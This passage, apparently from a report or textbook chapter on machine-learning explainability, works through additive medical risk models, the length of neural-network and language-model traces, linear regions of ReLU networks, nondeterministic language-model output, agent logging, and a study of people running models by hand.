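The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The term for asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, as in Lipton's account of the case. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care immediately, and this more aggressive treatment produced the pattern.

Researchers had come across this pattern in the mid-1990s, in a project to decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. A less accurate, rule-based model contained the rule that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not find out which other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression.

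The additive model also assigns a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-based model had no rules about either.

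A doctor can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the average score.

The curve for heart rate makes sense only to someone who knows how the data were recorded. In the data set, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, meaning "normal or not measured", and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range is not based on any data. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) makes the general point that experts can read what an explainable boosting machine has learned but cannot necessarily justify it.

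Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, too many for them to go through, so they showed the six largest terms for each of three patients. For one patient, with a predicted probability of 93%, these six terms add up to about 1.5. All the terms together must add up to about 4.8 to get from the constant to 93%, so more than two thirds of the explanation is missing. The full sum is exact, but it is too long to present even for a single output.

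### Forests and decision complexity

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and its output is their average or majority vote. If 310 of 500 trees give "yes", the output is "yes", and the trace consists of 500 paths, one through each tree, and the vote count. Each tree uses several inputs, unlike the trees in an explainable boosting machine, so the trees do not combine into one curve per input.

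In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) propose a measure for comparing different types of model called decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. For a tree they count all the nodes, and for a forest the nodes of all its trees. For a linear model they count the inputs and the intercept, and for a neural network the connections between neurons, each of which multiplies a number by a parameter.

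The table shows their measure for several models and the number of steps each takes to produce one output. The network has 20 inputs, a middle layer of 10 neurons and one output neuron, which makes 20 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 210 connections.

| Model | Decision complexity | Steps for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Rent formula | 4 | 6 |
| Message tree | 7 | 3 at most |
| Full tree with six questions per path | 127 | 6 |
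| Small network | 210 | about 430 |
| Linear model with 5,000 inputs | 5,001 | 10,000 |
| Forest of 500 full trees with six questions per path | 63,500 | 3,000 and a count |

The two columns rank the models differently. Jo and colleagues count every node of a tree, but a single prediction uses only one path through the tree, while a network uses all its connections for every prediction. Their measure is therefore more suitable for understanding a whole model than for explaining one output. It also doesn't account for whether the parameters mean anything to a reader.

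At ten seconds a step, a person would need a minute for the six-question tree, a little over an hour for the network, more than eight hours for the forest and nearly 28 hours for the large linear model. Whether a person can step through a model therefore depends on its size as well as its type. As Lipton argued, a compact network can be easier to step through than a huge linear model.

The type of model matters most when the model is too long to read in full. One coefficient of the large linear model still gives the exact effect of one input on the output, and one path through a huge tree still fully explains one prediction. But a single tree in the forest contributes only one of the 500 votes, and a single connection in the network gives only a product that is added to others in the next sum.

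## Why does the explanation grow too long for a multilayer network?

A multilayer neural network repeats one kind of calculation several times and uses the results of each round as the inputs to the next. Each round is a layer, and each number that a layer produces comes from one of its units, or neurons. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write the calculation for layer i as

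h(i) = f(h(i−1)W(i) + b(i))

Here h(i−1) is the list of numbers from the previous layer, and h(0) is the input. W(i) is a table of parameters called weights, with one column per unit, and b(i) is a list of parameters called biases, with one entry per unit. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by the weights in its column, adds up the products and adds its bias. This much is the same calculation as a linear regression. The unit then applies the activation function f to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Computing the layers from input to output is called the forward pass.

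### A network worked by hand

The following network has two inputs, a middle layer of two units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − 2·x2)

h2 = max(0, −x1 + x2 + 1)

y = 2·h1 + 3·h2 + 1

For the input (3, 1), h1 = max(0, 3 − 2) = 1 and h2 = max(0, −3 + 1 + 1) = max(0, −1) = 0. The output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 = 3. For the input (1, 2), h1 = max(0, 1 − 4) = 0 and h2 = max(0, −1 + 2 + 1) = 2, so the output is 0 + 6 + 1 = 7.

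The full trace has six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons with zero. Anyone can do this in a couple of minutes, so the network easily passes Lipton's test. But it is already harder to describe than the rent formula, because no single coefficient describes the effect of x1. Near (3, 1), only h1 is positive, so the network equals 2 × (x1 − 2·x2) + 1, or 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 1. Near (1, 2), only h2 is positive, so the network equals −3·x1 + 3·x2 + 4. A small increase in x1 therefore raises the output near the first input and lowers it near the second. If x2 stays at 1 while x1 goes from 0 to 4 in whole steps, the output is 7, 4, 1, 3 and 5.

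The explanation grows too long because of the activation function. Without it, the two layers would merge into one formula, 2 × (x1 − 2·x2) + 3 × (−x1 + x2 + 1) + 1 = −x1 − x2 + 4. Any number of layers would merge in the same way into an ordinary linear model.

Danish, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Lens*, also trace the opacity of networks to this function and call a layer unexplainable once the function has been applied. That claim is too strong for ReLU, because comparing a number with zero is as easy to follow as adding two numbers. However, the comparison does prevent the layers from merging into a shorter formula.

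### Counting the steps

A layer with m incoming numbers and n units takes m × n multiplications and about as many additions. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels might have 784 inputs, a middle layer of 128 units and 10 output units, one for each digit. The highest output determines the answer. The middle layer takes 784 × 128 = 100,352 multiplications and the output layer takes 128 × 10 = 1,280, for a total of 101,632. Each multiplication uses its own weight, so with the 138 biases the network has 101,770 parameters.

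A person who took five seconds per multiplication would need about 141 hours for one image, and the additions would double that. The trace would fill more than 2,000 pages at 50 multiplications per page. A second middle layer of 128 units would add another 16,384 multiplications.

Language models follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each parameter in use requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, a single token would take about 630 years.

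Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. According to Mistral (2025), its Large 3 model has 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion. One token therefore takes about 82 billion operations, or 2,600 years at one operation per second. A question and answer totaling 600 tokens would take about 1.6 million years.

Mistral released the weights of Large 3's successor, Large 4, in October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives only the total size in its headline figure. A token takes about 3,850 years if Large 4 uses the same share of its parameters as Large 3, and about 63,000 years if it uses all of them.

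These estimates are too low for long texts because language models also compare each token with earlier ones, in a step called attention. Part of that work grows with the length of the text rather than with the number of parameters.

### Values without names

The network's trace is hard to interpret as well as long. In the rent formula, each intermediate value has a meaning, such as the 720 euros for floor area. In the digit network, a typical line of the trace might be 0.31 × 0.07 = 0.0217, where 0.31 is the brightness of a pixel and 0.07 is a weight. This product is added to 783 others, and nobody chose what the sum should represent. A reader can therefore check the line without learning anything about how the network recognises a 7.

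Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the variables that matter in a network's computation "features". They write that features are generally neither neurons nor parameters, and that researchers have to propose and discover them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. So a reader with unlimited time to study every neuron and parameter would still have the wrong list of variables.

Danish and colleagues studied individual neurons in networks trained on ten household datasets to forecast energy use. They tested statistically whether each neuron in the first layer responds mainly to one input or to several. Most responded to several, and in deeper layers they classed more than 90% of neurons as having mixed influences.

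This is expected, since each neuron in a fully connected layer receives every incoming number. The values may still be meaningful. Doctors, for example, combine height and weight into a value they call body mass index. But someone has to find such a name for each neuron's value, and one may not exist.

### Interactions between inputs

Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the small network, raising x1 raises the output at (3, 1) but lowers it at (3, 4), where h1 is 0 and h2 is 2. Since x1 is 3 in both cases, the change in direction is due to x2.

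An additive model can include the joint effect of two inputs, which can be shown as a heat map. But 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, and a unit in the digit network can combine all 784 pixels at once.

Some tasks require an interaction between inputs. In the exclusive-or problem, the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Raising the first input from 0 to 1 should raise the output if the second is 0 and lower it if the second is 1. A linear model has only one fixed coefficient per input, so it cannot give the correct output in every case.

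Interactions can also make an explanation hard to find, even for a computer. Barceló and colleagues studied models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Among other things, they asked how few inputs have to change to flip the output, as a rejected applicant might ask. For a linear model, a computer can rank the inputs by how far changing each would move the total, then change them in that order until the output flips.

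This fails in a network because two changes that do nothing separately may flip the output together. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no method can solve it quickly for every network unless P = NP, which is an open question. Trying all combinations is impractical, since there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of 784 pixels.

The proof concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. Linear models are also not always easier to analyze than networks. For example, when some inputs are fixed, counting how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes" is as hard for linear models as for networks. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty measures how well people understand a model.

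The three difficulties can occur separately. The linear model with 5,000 inputs has a long trace but no interactions, while the small network has a short trace but no fixed effect for x1. The digit network has all three difficulties: a long trace, interactions and 128 unnamed intermediate values.

### A linear formula around each input

A serious objection is that a ReLU network is exactly linear around almost any input, as the small network is near (3, 1). An explanation could therefore give that linear formula, with one coefficient per input variable, instead of the whole trace.

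To find the formula, we run the forward pass and note which units have a positive sum. This list is the activation pattern. Units with a positive sum are "on" and pass it along unchanged, while the others are "off" and contribute nothing. With the off units removed, the layers merge. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the general formula. For one middle layer and an input x, it comes to

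y = x·W(1)·D·W(2) + b(1)·D·W(2) + b(2)

where D is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The small network has four possible patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Formula | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 1 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Off | On | −3·x1 + 3·x2 + 4 | (1, 2) | 7 |
| On | On | −x1 − x2 + 4 | (−1, −1) | 6 |
| Off | Off | 1 | (5, 3) | 1 |

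All inputs with the same pattern share a formula, and the set of such inputs is a linear region.

For the digit network, the formula for one output has 784 coefficients and an intercept. A person could use it to work out the exact score for the digit 7 in about 65 minutes, and all ten scores in about 11 hours, compared with 141 hours for the full set of multiplications. The coefficients also give the exact effect of making a pixel slightly brighter, which the trace does not show directly.

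However, the formula doesn't show why these units were on and the others off. To check that it is the right formula for an image, a reader would have to work out the sign of all 128 sums in the middle layer, which takes 100,352 multiplications. That is nearly all the work of running the network, so the formula saves much work only for a reader who accepts the pattern of on and off units on trust.

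The formula also fails outside its region. At (3, 1), it predicts that lowering x1 to 1 would give an output of −1, but the network's output at (1, 1) is 4. The coefficients alone don't show where the formula stops working. A borrower can use them to estimate the effect of earning a little more, but they may give her the wrong answer for a much larger income.

### Trees and paths

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) include the missing conditions by converting the whole network into an exactly equivalent decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one unit is on. For the small network, the first level tests whether x1 − 2·x2 > 0, and the second tests whether −x1 + x2 + 1 > 0. Each of the four end points has one of the formulas in the table.

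The digit network would need 128 questions on every path, and there could be up to 2^128 paths (about 3.4 × 10^38). Each question involves a weighted sum of 784 pixels, unlike a question such as "Is the message long?". Even a single path is about as long as the original trace.

Their program builds only the paths that the training data use and can add others later. Extrapolating from their measurements, they estimate that it would take 3 to 30 minutes for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, compared with around 6 × 10^49 years for an earlier program. But they write that interpretability "remains theoretical in nature" unless the tree is simplified further.

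They simplify it by reporting each input's contribution, which is its coefficient times its value. At (3, 1), x1 contributes 6, x2 contributes −4 and the intercept contributes 1, for a total of 3. LIME and SHAP gave different results, and only the exact contributions matched the expected answer when it was known. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that an input's "importance" has more than one meaning, so a comparison like this can favour the meaning its designers prefer.

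*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) splits the linear formula into routes through the network. At (3, 1), the route from x1 through h1 to the output has a coefficient of 1 × 2 = 2, and the route from x2 through h1 has −2 × 2 = −4. This keeps some information about the process that is lost when the coefficients are combined. The digit network has 784 × 128 × 10 routes, or just over a million, and each further layer multiplies the number by its width. Routes through units that are off drop out, but a reader would still need a way to choose among the rest.

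### Linear maps of language models

Most current language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, as well as attention and a step that rescales each list of numbers, so they are not exactly linear around an input. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) nevertheless found a linear map that reproduces a language model's output almost exactly for a given text.

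His method freezes the nonlinear parts of the calculation at the values they have for that text, so the remaining calculation is linear. A much simpler example is y = x × x at x = 3. If we freeze one factor at 3, we get y = 3 × x, which correctly gives 9.

The method worked on models from several families with up to 70 billion parameters. With standard 32-bit numbers, the relative error was about one in a million. Every token in the text gets its own table of coefficients. In a model with 3 billion parameters, each table has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or more than 9 million entries. Eight tokens need about 75 million coefficients, far fewer than the billions of operations in the trace but still too many to read.

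Golden found that a few directions in these tables account for most of the output. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", he translated the strongest directions back into words. The input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions included "most", the model's prediction. He could also translate the intermediate results of later layers, but those of the early layers were unintelligible.

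This is useful evidence about which words the model combined, but it explains less than the small error suggests. In the example, y = 3·x gives 12 at x = 4, while the correct answer is 16. The formula also gets the effect of a tiny change at x = 3 wrong, because x × x rises at a rate of 6 there, not 3. A coefficient in Golden's map therefore doesn't mean the same thing as one in a rent formula or in a ReLU network's local formula. Golden notes that the map changes greatly a short distance from the original input, and that every new text needs a new map.

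People also want the frozen values explained. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier word, but the map takes those amounts as given. An exact match at one point is easy to get, since any output can be written as a coefficient times a nonzero input. The map is useful because its coefficients come from the model's own parts.

Golden and two colleagues applied the idea to biology in Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025). They used ReLU networks without biases, for which the linear formula has no intercept. In simulated genetic data, averaging the coefficients over the test cases recovered the genes' separate effects. A further calculation on pairs of genes recovered their interactions.

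They had the advantage of knowing what to look for. Averaging can also conceal an effect. In the small network, the average of 2 and −3 is −0.5, which is not the coefficient of x1 in any region. They accept that their method replaces one nonlinear network with "a large collection of linear models".

### How many linear regions can there be?

The table of formulas is a complete explanation for a network with only four regions, like the small one, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of units. An example network from Sudjianto and colleagues with two inputs and six hidden units (two in the first layer and four in the second) has 22 regions. In the digit network, all 2^128 patterns can occur if the pixels can take any values and no unit's weights are an exact combination of the others'. Real pixel values have limits, so the number for actual images may be smaller.

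For deeper networks, *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) cites an upper bound that grows like n^(pL), where n is the width of the widest layer, p the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers. With two inputs and a width of 10, going from one hidden layer to three raises the bound from the order of 100 to the order of a million. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls listing all the formulas of a typical network "wildly impractical". Even the paper's network for the exclusive-or problem has a fourth formula that complicates an otherwise simple picture.

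Trained networks seem to have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) trained a network with 96 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and counted the regions along straight lines through the space of possible images. A line crossed roughly as many regions as the network had hidden neurons. Making the network memorise wrong labels raised the number only slightly. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) likewise says that networks rarely approach the maximum.

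This makes the problem smaller, but probably not small enough, because a straight line misses most regions. For example, four lines can divide a sheet of paper into 11 regions, but another straight line crosses at most five of them. The space of images has 784 dimensions, so the total number of regions could be enormous even though one line crosses only 96.

The exact number of linear regions is hard to compute. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact counts for digit-recognition networks with only 22 hidden neurons, and these required a large computer. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove that exact counting is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer, under a standard assumption. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide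 whether the network has more than one region, and so whether it is just a linear model.

They also found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. A small network in their paper has three, four, five or seven regions, depending on the definition. For example, two neighbouring sets of inputs may have different activation patterns but the same formula, and researchers disagree about whether to count them as one region or two.

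For someone who wants an explanation, the number of inputs that share a formula matters more than the total number of formulas. Sudjianto and colleagues found regions that contained a single training example and called them a critical problem for networks with more parameters than they need. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a trained network may have a nearly unique pattern for each input. If every loan applicant has her own formula, the lender can give her an exact one, but it won't show how the model treats applicants in general.

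Cheng and colleagues shorten the explanation by merging regions. They train a simpler network with one hidden layer to imitate the original, group similar activation patterns, and fit one linear model to each group. The explanation then consists of a few formulas and a separate model that approximates which inputs go to which group. In their tests on six data sets, the predictions were competitive with those of similar methods. But the formulas only approximate the original network, and using more groups to get closer to it can make the assignment of inputs to groups less stable.

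## What if the model keeps changing or gives random answers?

The formula y = f(x; θ) gives a single output only if x contains everything else that affects the output and θ stays the same. Many systems in use don't meet one of these conditions, so the same question can get two different answers, and an explanation of one doesn't fit the other. The usual fix is to record more, such as the parameters in use at the time or a missing part of the input.

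### Parameters that change in use

People call a model "adaptive" in two senses. Almost every machine-learning model adapts during training, after which its developers freeze the parameters. The rent formula is adaptive only in this sense, so its explanation stays valid for as long as the formula is used. Other models keep adjusting their parameters while in use.

Suppose a model predicts rent from floor area alone, using rent = w × area. On Monday, w is 15, so the prediction for a flat of 60 square metres is 900 euros. That evening, a flat of 50 square metres rents for 800. The model's prediction for it was 750, an error of 50. An online update changes the parameter after each new example, here by the rule

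new w = old w + 0.0001 × error × area

The new w is 15 + 0.0001 × 50 × 50 = 15.25. On Tuesday, the prediction for the 60-square-metre flat is 15.25 × 60 = 915. The calculation 15 × 60 = 900 still correctly explains Monday's output, but it no longer gives the current one.

The simplest fix is to store each value of w with its date. The alternative is to treat the updates as part of the process and list the starting value, the rule and every example in order. The order matters. If a flat of 80 square metres then rents for 1,200, the model's prediction is 1,220, the error is −20, and w falls to 15.09. If that flat had come first, the prediction would have been exactly right, and w would have ended at 15.25. The full history explains how w got its value but grows with every update, while an explanation using the dated value takes only one line.

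When a chatbot seems to learn during a conversation, its parameters usually stay fixed, and the earlier messages become part of its next input.

### Version records and change plans

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, publishes guidance on explaining AI decisions. Its checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* includes recording each update, how each version changed and how this affects the outputs.

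For medical software, regulators have gone further. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 makes an exception for changes that follow a plan the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both changes that people make and those that the software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". It recommends that a plan contain:

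- a description of the specific changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. If a manufacturer releases a retrained model that missed its pass mark, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized.

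The 2024 text also recommends warning users in the labelling that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. As changes take effect, the labelling should describe them, along with current performance and the relevant data. A version history is one suggested way to inform users.

In August 2026, regulators from several countries published common principles in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Under these principles, the labelling should match the version the user has and leave out future changes. A change control plan can specify whether a change applies to every device or only to a particular hospital or patient. With local changes, two hospitals may run the same product with different parameters, so a correct explanation at one may be wrong at the other. The principles set no requirements of their own, and some countries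 may not accept such plans or may not allow local changes.

With these records, a doctor can find out which version produced a score and how well that version performed in tests. Recomputing the score also requires a stored copy of that version's parameters, which a version history doesn't contain.

None of this yet settles how to treat medical devices that generate text. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on them in August. It has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

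### The rest of a language model's input

Suppose a tenant types "Can I keep a dog?" into a letting agency's chatbot. The input that determines the answer may also include:

- **System instructions**, which the agency places before every conversation, such as an instruction to answer only from the tenancy agreement.
- **Memory**, meaning earlier messages and notes saved from previous conversations, such as the number of the tenant's flat.
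- **Retrieved documents**, which the software looks up and adds to the text, such as the clause on pets.
- **The random seed**, a number that fixes the random choices the software makes while it writes the answer, along with settings that control how it uses them.

The tenant sees five words of an input that may be thousands of words long. A neighbour who types the same question may get the opposite answer because the software retrieved a different agreement. The chatbot looks arbitrary to them, although the function and its parameters are the same. If the agency logs only the question, it can't explain either answer later.

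### Sampling

A language model's calculation ends in a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step then picks one, usually at random. Suppose the text so far is "The flat is" and only three words are possible. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and finds the word whose range contains it:

| Next word | Probability | Range | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
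| quiet | 50% | 0 to 0.5 | 65.8% | 0 to 0.658 |
| bright | 30% | 0.5 to 0.8 | 23.7% | 0.658 to 0.895 |
| small | 20% | 0.8 to 1 | 10.5% | 0.895 to 1 |

A draw of 0.62 gives "bright". The temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, and the same draw then gives "quiet". At a temperature of zero, it takes the most probable word whatever the draw.

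The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed determines its whole sequence. If the seed is recorded, sampling adds only a draw and a look-up per token to the trace. The trace is impractical to read because of its length, and the draws add almost nothing to that length. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton writes in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that the outputs of language models are "probabilistic and therefore defy step by step tracing", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

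Sampling limits what an explanation can contain. The model's calculation explains why "bright" had a probability of 30%. Sampling selected it over the more probable "quiet" because the random draw was 0.62, and there is no further reason for that selection.

### Different answers with sampling switched off

A language model can give different texts for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, when the text should always be the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this temperature. They generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

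All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Starting at the next token, 992 texts gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Later splits produced the remaining variety.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

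Researchers agree on this much but not on why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how a graphics processor schedules the many calculations it runs in parallel. Thinking Machines quote this explanation but reject it as the main cause. When they multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a processor, every result was identical down to the last digit.

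They attribute the varying answers to batch size, the number of users' requests a server handles together. The server's software splits up the additions differently depending on that number, so it does the same additions for a request in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. The evidence favours it, since the remedy based on it worked.

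A change in the last digit usually makes no difference to the text, but it matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model continued with "have" instead, and every later token depended on that different text.

They also measured the effect on test scores by running four models at a temperature of zero in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. That was the most extreme case, and the test has only 30 problems,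 so each problem is worth more than 3 points. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

### Fixing the order

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. For example, ordinary software might split 1,000 numbers among several processor cores in four groups of 250 at one moment and in a different number of groups at another. The new routines always use groups of 256, with the last 232 numbers in a smaller group. With these routines, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

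The remedy slows the model down. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later implementation that was about 34% slower than the ordinary software on average. The result can still change with a different processor or software version, so a record has to include those too.

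Yuan and colleagues propose calculating with 32-bit numbers instead, which carry about seven decimal digits rather than two or three. This removed nearly all the variation in their tests, but a flip can still happen. Many systems use neither remedy. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026), a prompt at temperature zero may still produce different text when it is run in a batch than when it is run alone.

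These results qualify Buijsman's point that the abstract model and the running program give the same output if the code has no bugs and the hardware works. Even when nothing is broken, the order of addition makes a difference in the running program, which it wouldn't in exact arithmetic. A full trace therefore has to list the additions in the order the computer performed them. With that order included, the output follows from the input as strictly as in the rent formula. Thinking Machines make the same point about the server, which always gives the same outputs for exactly the same set of requests, although a single user can't see the other requests in the set.

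### Where an agent's process ends

An agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. Suppose someone asks an agent to find the cheapest flat per square metre in a district:

1. The model takes in the task and outputs a search request.
2. The agent's software sends the request to a listings website, which returns three flats.
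3. The model takes in the task and the three flats, and outputs a request for a calculation.
4. The software runs the calculation and adds the result to the text.
5. The model takes in all of this and outputs a recommendation.

The model's process ends each time it finishes an output, and whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next input. The agent's process runs from the task to the recommendation and includes all five steps. It doesn't include how the website chose the three flats, so an explanation of the agent takes those flats as given, just as the rent formula takes the floor area as given, however it was measured.

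That boundary is a choice, and sometimes the wrong one. For example, if the website lists landlords who pay for advertising at the top, a tenant who wants to know why the agent missed a cheaper flat needs an explanation that includes the website.

Running the agent again a day later may give a different recommendation, even with the same parameters, seed and order of addition, because one of the flats is no longer available. Reproducing the original recommendation requires a log of everything the tools returned. If the tools do more than look things up, the rerun must use the logged results instead of calling the tools. Otherwise, an agent that applied for a flat would apply again.

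Debevoise calls an account of such steps process explainability and distinguishes it from model explainability. The firm made the cover picture for its article with ChatGPT and could disclose the first prompt, every later version and the final human review, but it could not explain why the model used a particular font. Similarly, the agent's log contains the input and output of each model run, but not the calculations in between.

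### Reproducing an output and understanding it

With the right records and routines, an engineer can produce the same text about Feynman a thousand times without learning why the model wrote "Queens". People can also understand an output that nobody can reproduce. If someone deletes Monday's value of w, nobody can recalculate the 900 euros, but anyone who knows the formula and the update rule still understands how the model makes such a prediction.

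Reproducibility helps us understand a model mainly by making experiments easier to interpret. To test whether a word in the prompt affects the answer, researchers can delete it and run the model again. Suppose the answer then changes from "Queens, New York" to "New York City". On an ordinary server, the deletion may have caused the change, or the second run may have been one of the 8 in 1,000 that give "New York City" even without the deletion. If the server always adds numbers in the same order, only the deletion can have caused the change.

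A single reproducible answer can still give a misleading picture of the model. If two words have probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, a fixed order always produces the same one and hides how close the other was. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic output altogether and treats the variability as valuable. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers who have the resources turn on sampling, run the model many times and report the average with its margin of error. That method is better for learning how a model tends to answer, but someone disputing a particular answer needs the record of that run.

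## Is there evidence that simple models are easier to explain?

Researchers have looked for evidence in two ways. Some gave people models to run by hand and counted the correct answers. Others proved theorems about how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, such as what a rejected applicant would have to change to get a loan.

### Running models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) paid 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. They analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried.

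For each model, people first worked out its yes-or-no output for a given input, which is Lipton's test of simulatability. They then answered a "what if" question by giving the new output after one number in the input changed. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blank form for repeating them. A defence lawyer might need the first skill to check a client's risk score and the second to argue about how a small change in the facts would affect it.

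The models had two to five inputs, named only by letters, so nobody could use outside knowledge. People got the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets, on which they multiplied each input by its weight and added up the results. The network's worksheet had one page per layer, and each layer had three units.

| Model | Correct output | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
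| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone who guessed would get each task right half the time and both right a quarter of the time, so the percentages overstate people's ability. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, only about 54% knew the tree's output, 27% the regression's and 20% the network's. These figures are rough, since a person can make an arithmetic mistake and still reach the right yes-or-no answer. Even so, most people probably couldn't run a logistic regression with at most five inputs, which textbooks treat as a standard example of a simple model.

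The tree's lead is far too large to be due to chance. The regression's lead over the network is less certain, because it was statistically significant on "what if" questions but not on running the model. Slack and colleagues also could not show that people did better than guessing on the network's "what if" questions.

Neither of the last two results shows that there was no difference. The researchers made their tests 28 times stricter to allow for the number of comparisons they considered. Without that correction, a regression lead as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a "what if" score as far from half as the network's would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A larger study might well have confirmed both differences.

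### Length and layout

People took longer when a model needed more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes running a network. Slack and colleagues suspect that participants kept going because they feared losing their pay, and that people with less time would give up.

Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but neither the regressions nor the networks showed a clear trend, possibly because they varied too little in size. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them after a trial run took too long.

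They suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. Their count includes the computer's bookkeeping, so a tree path of five questions counts as 17 operations and one of ten questions as 32. The limit is tentative because the only models that large were networks, so something about networks other than the number of operations could have caused the difficulty.

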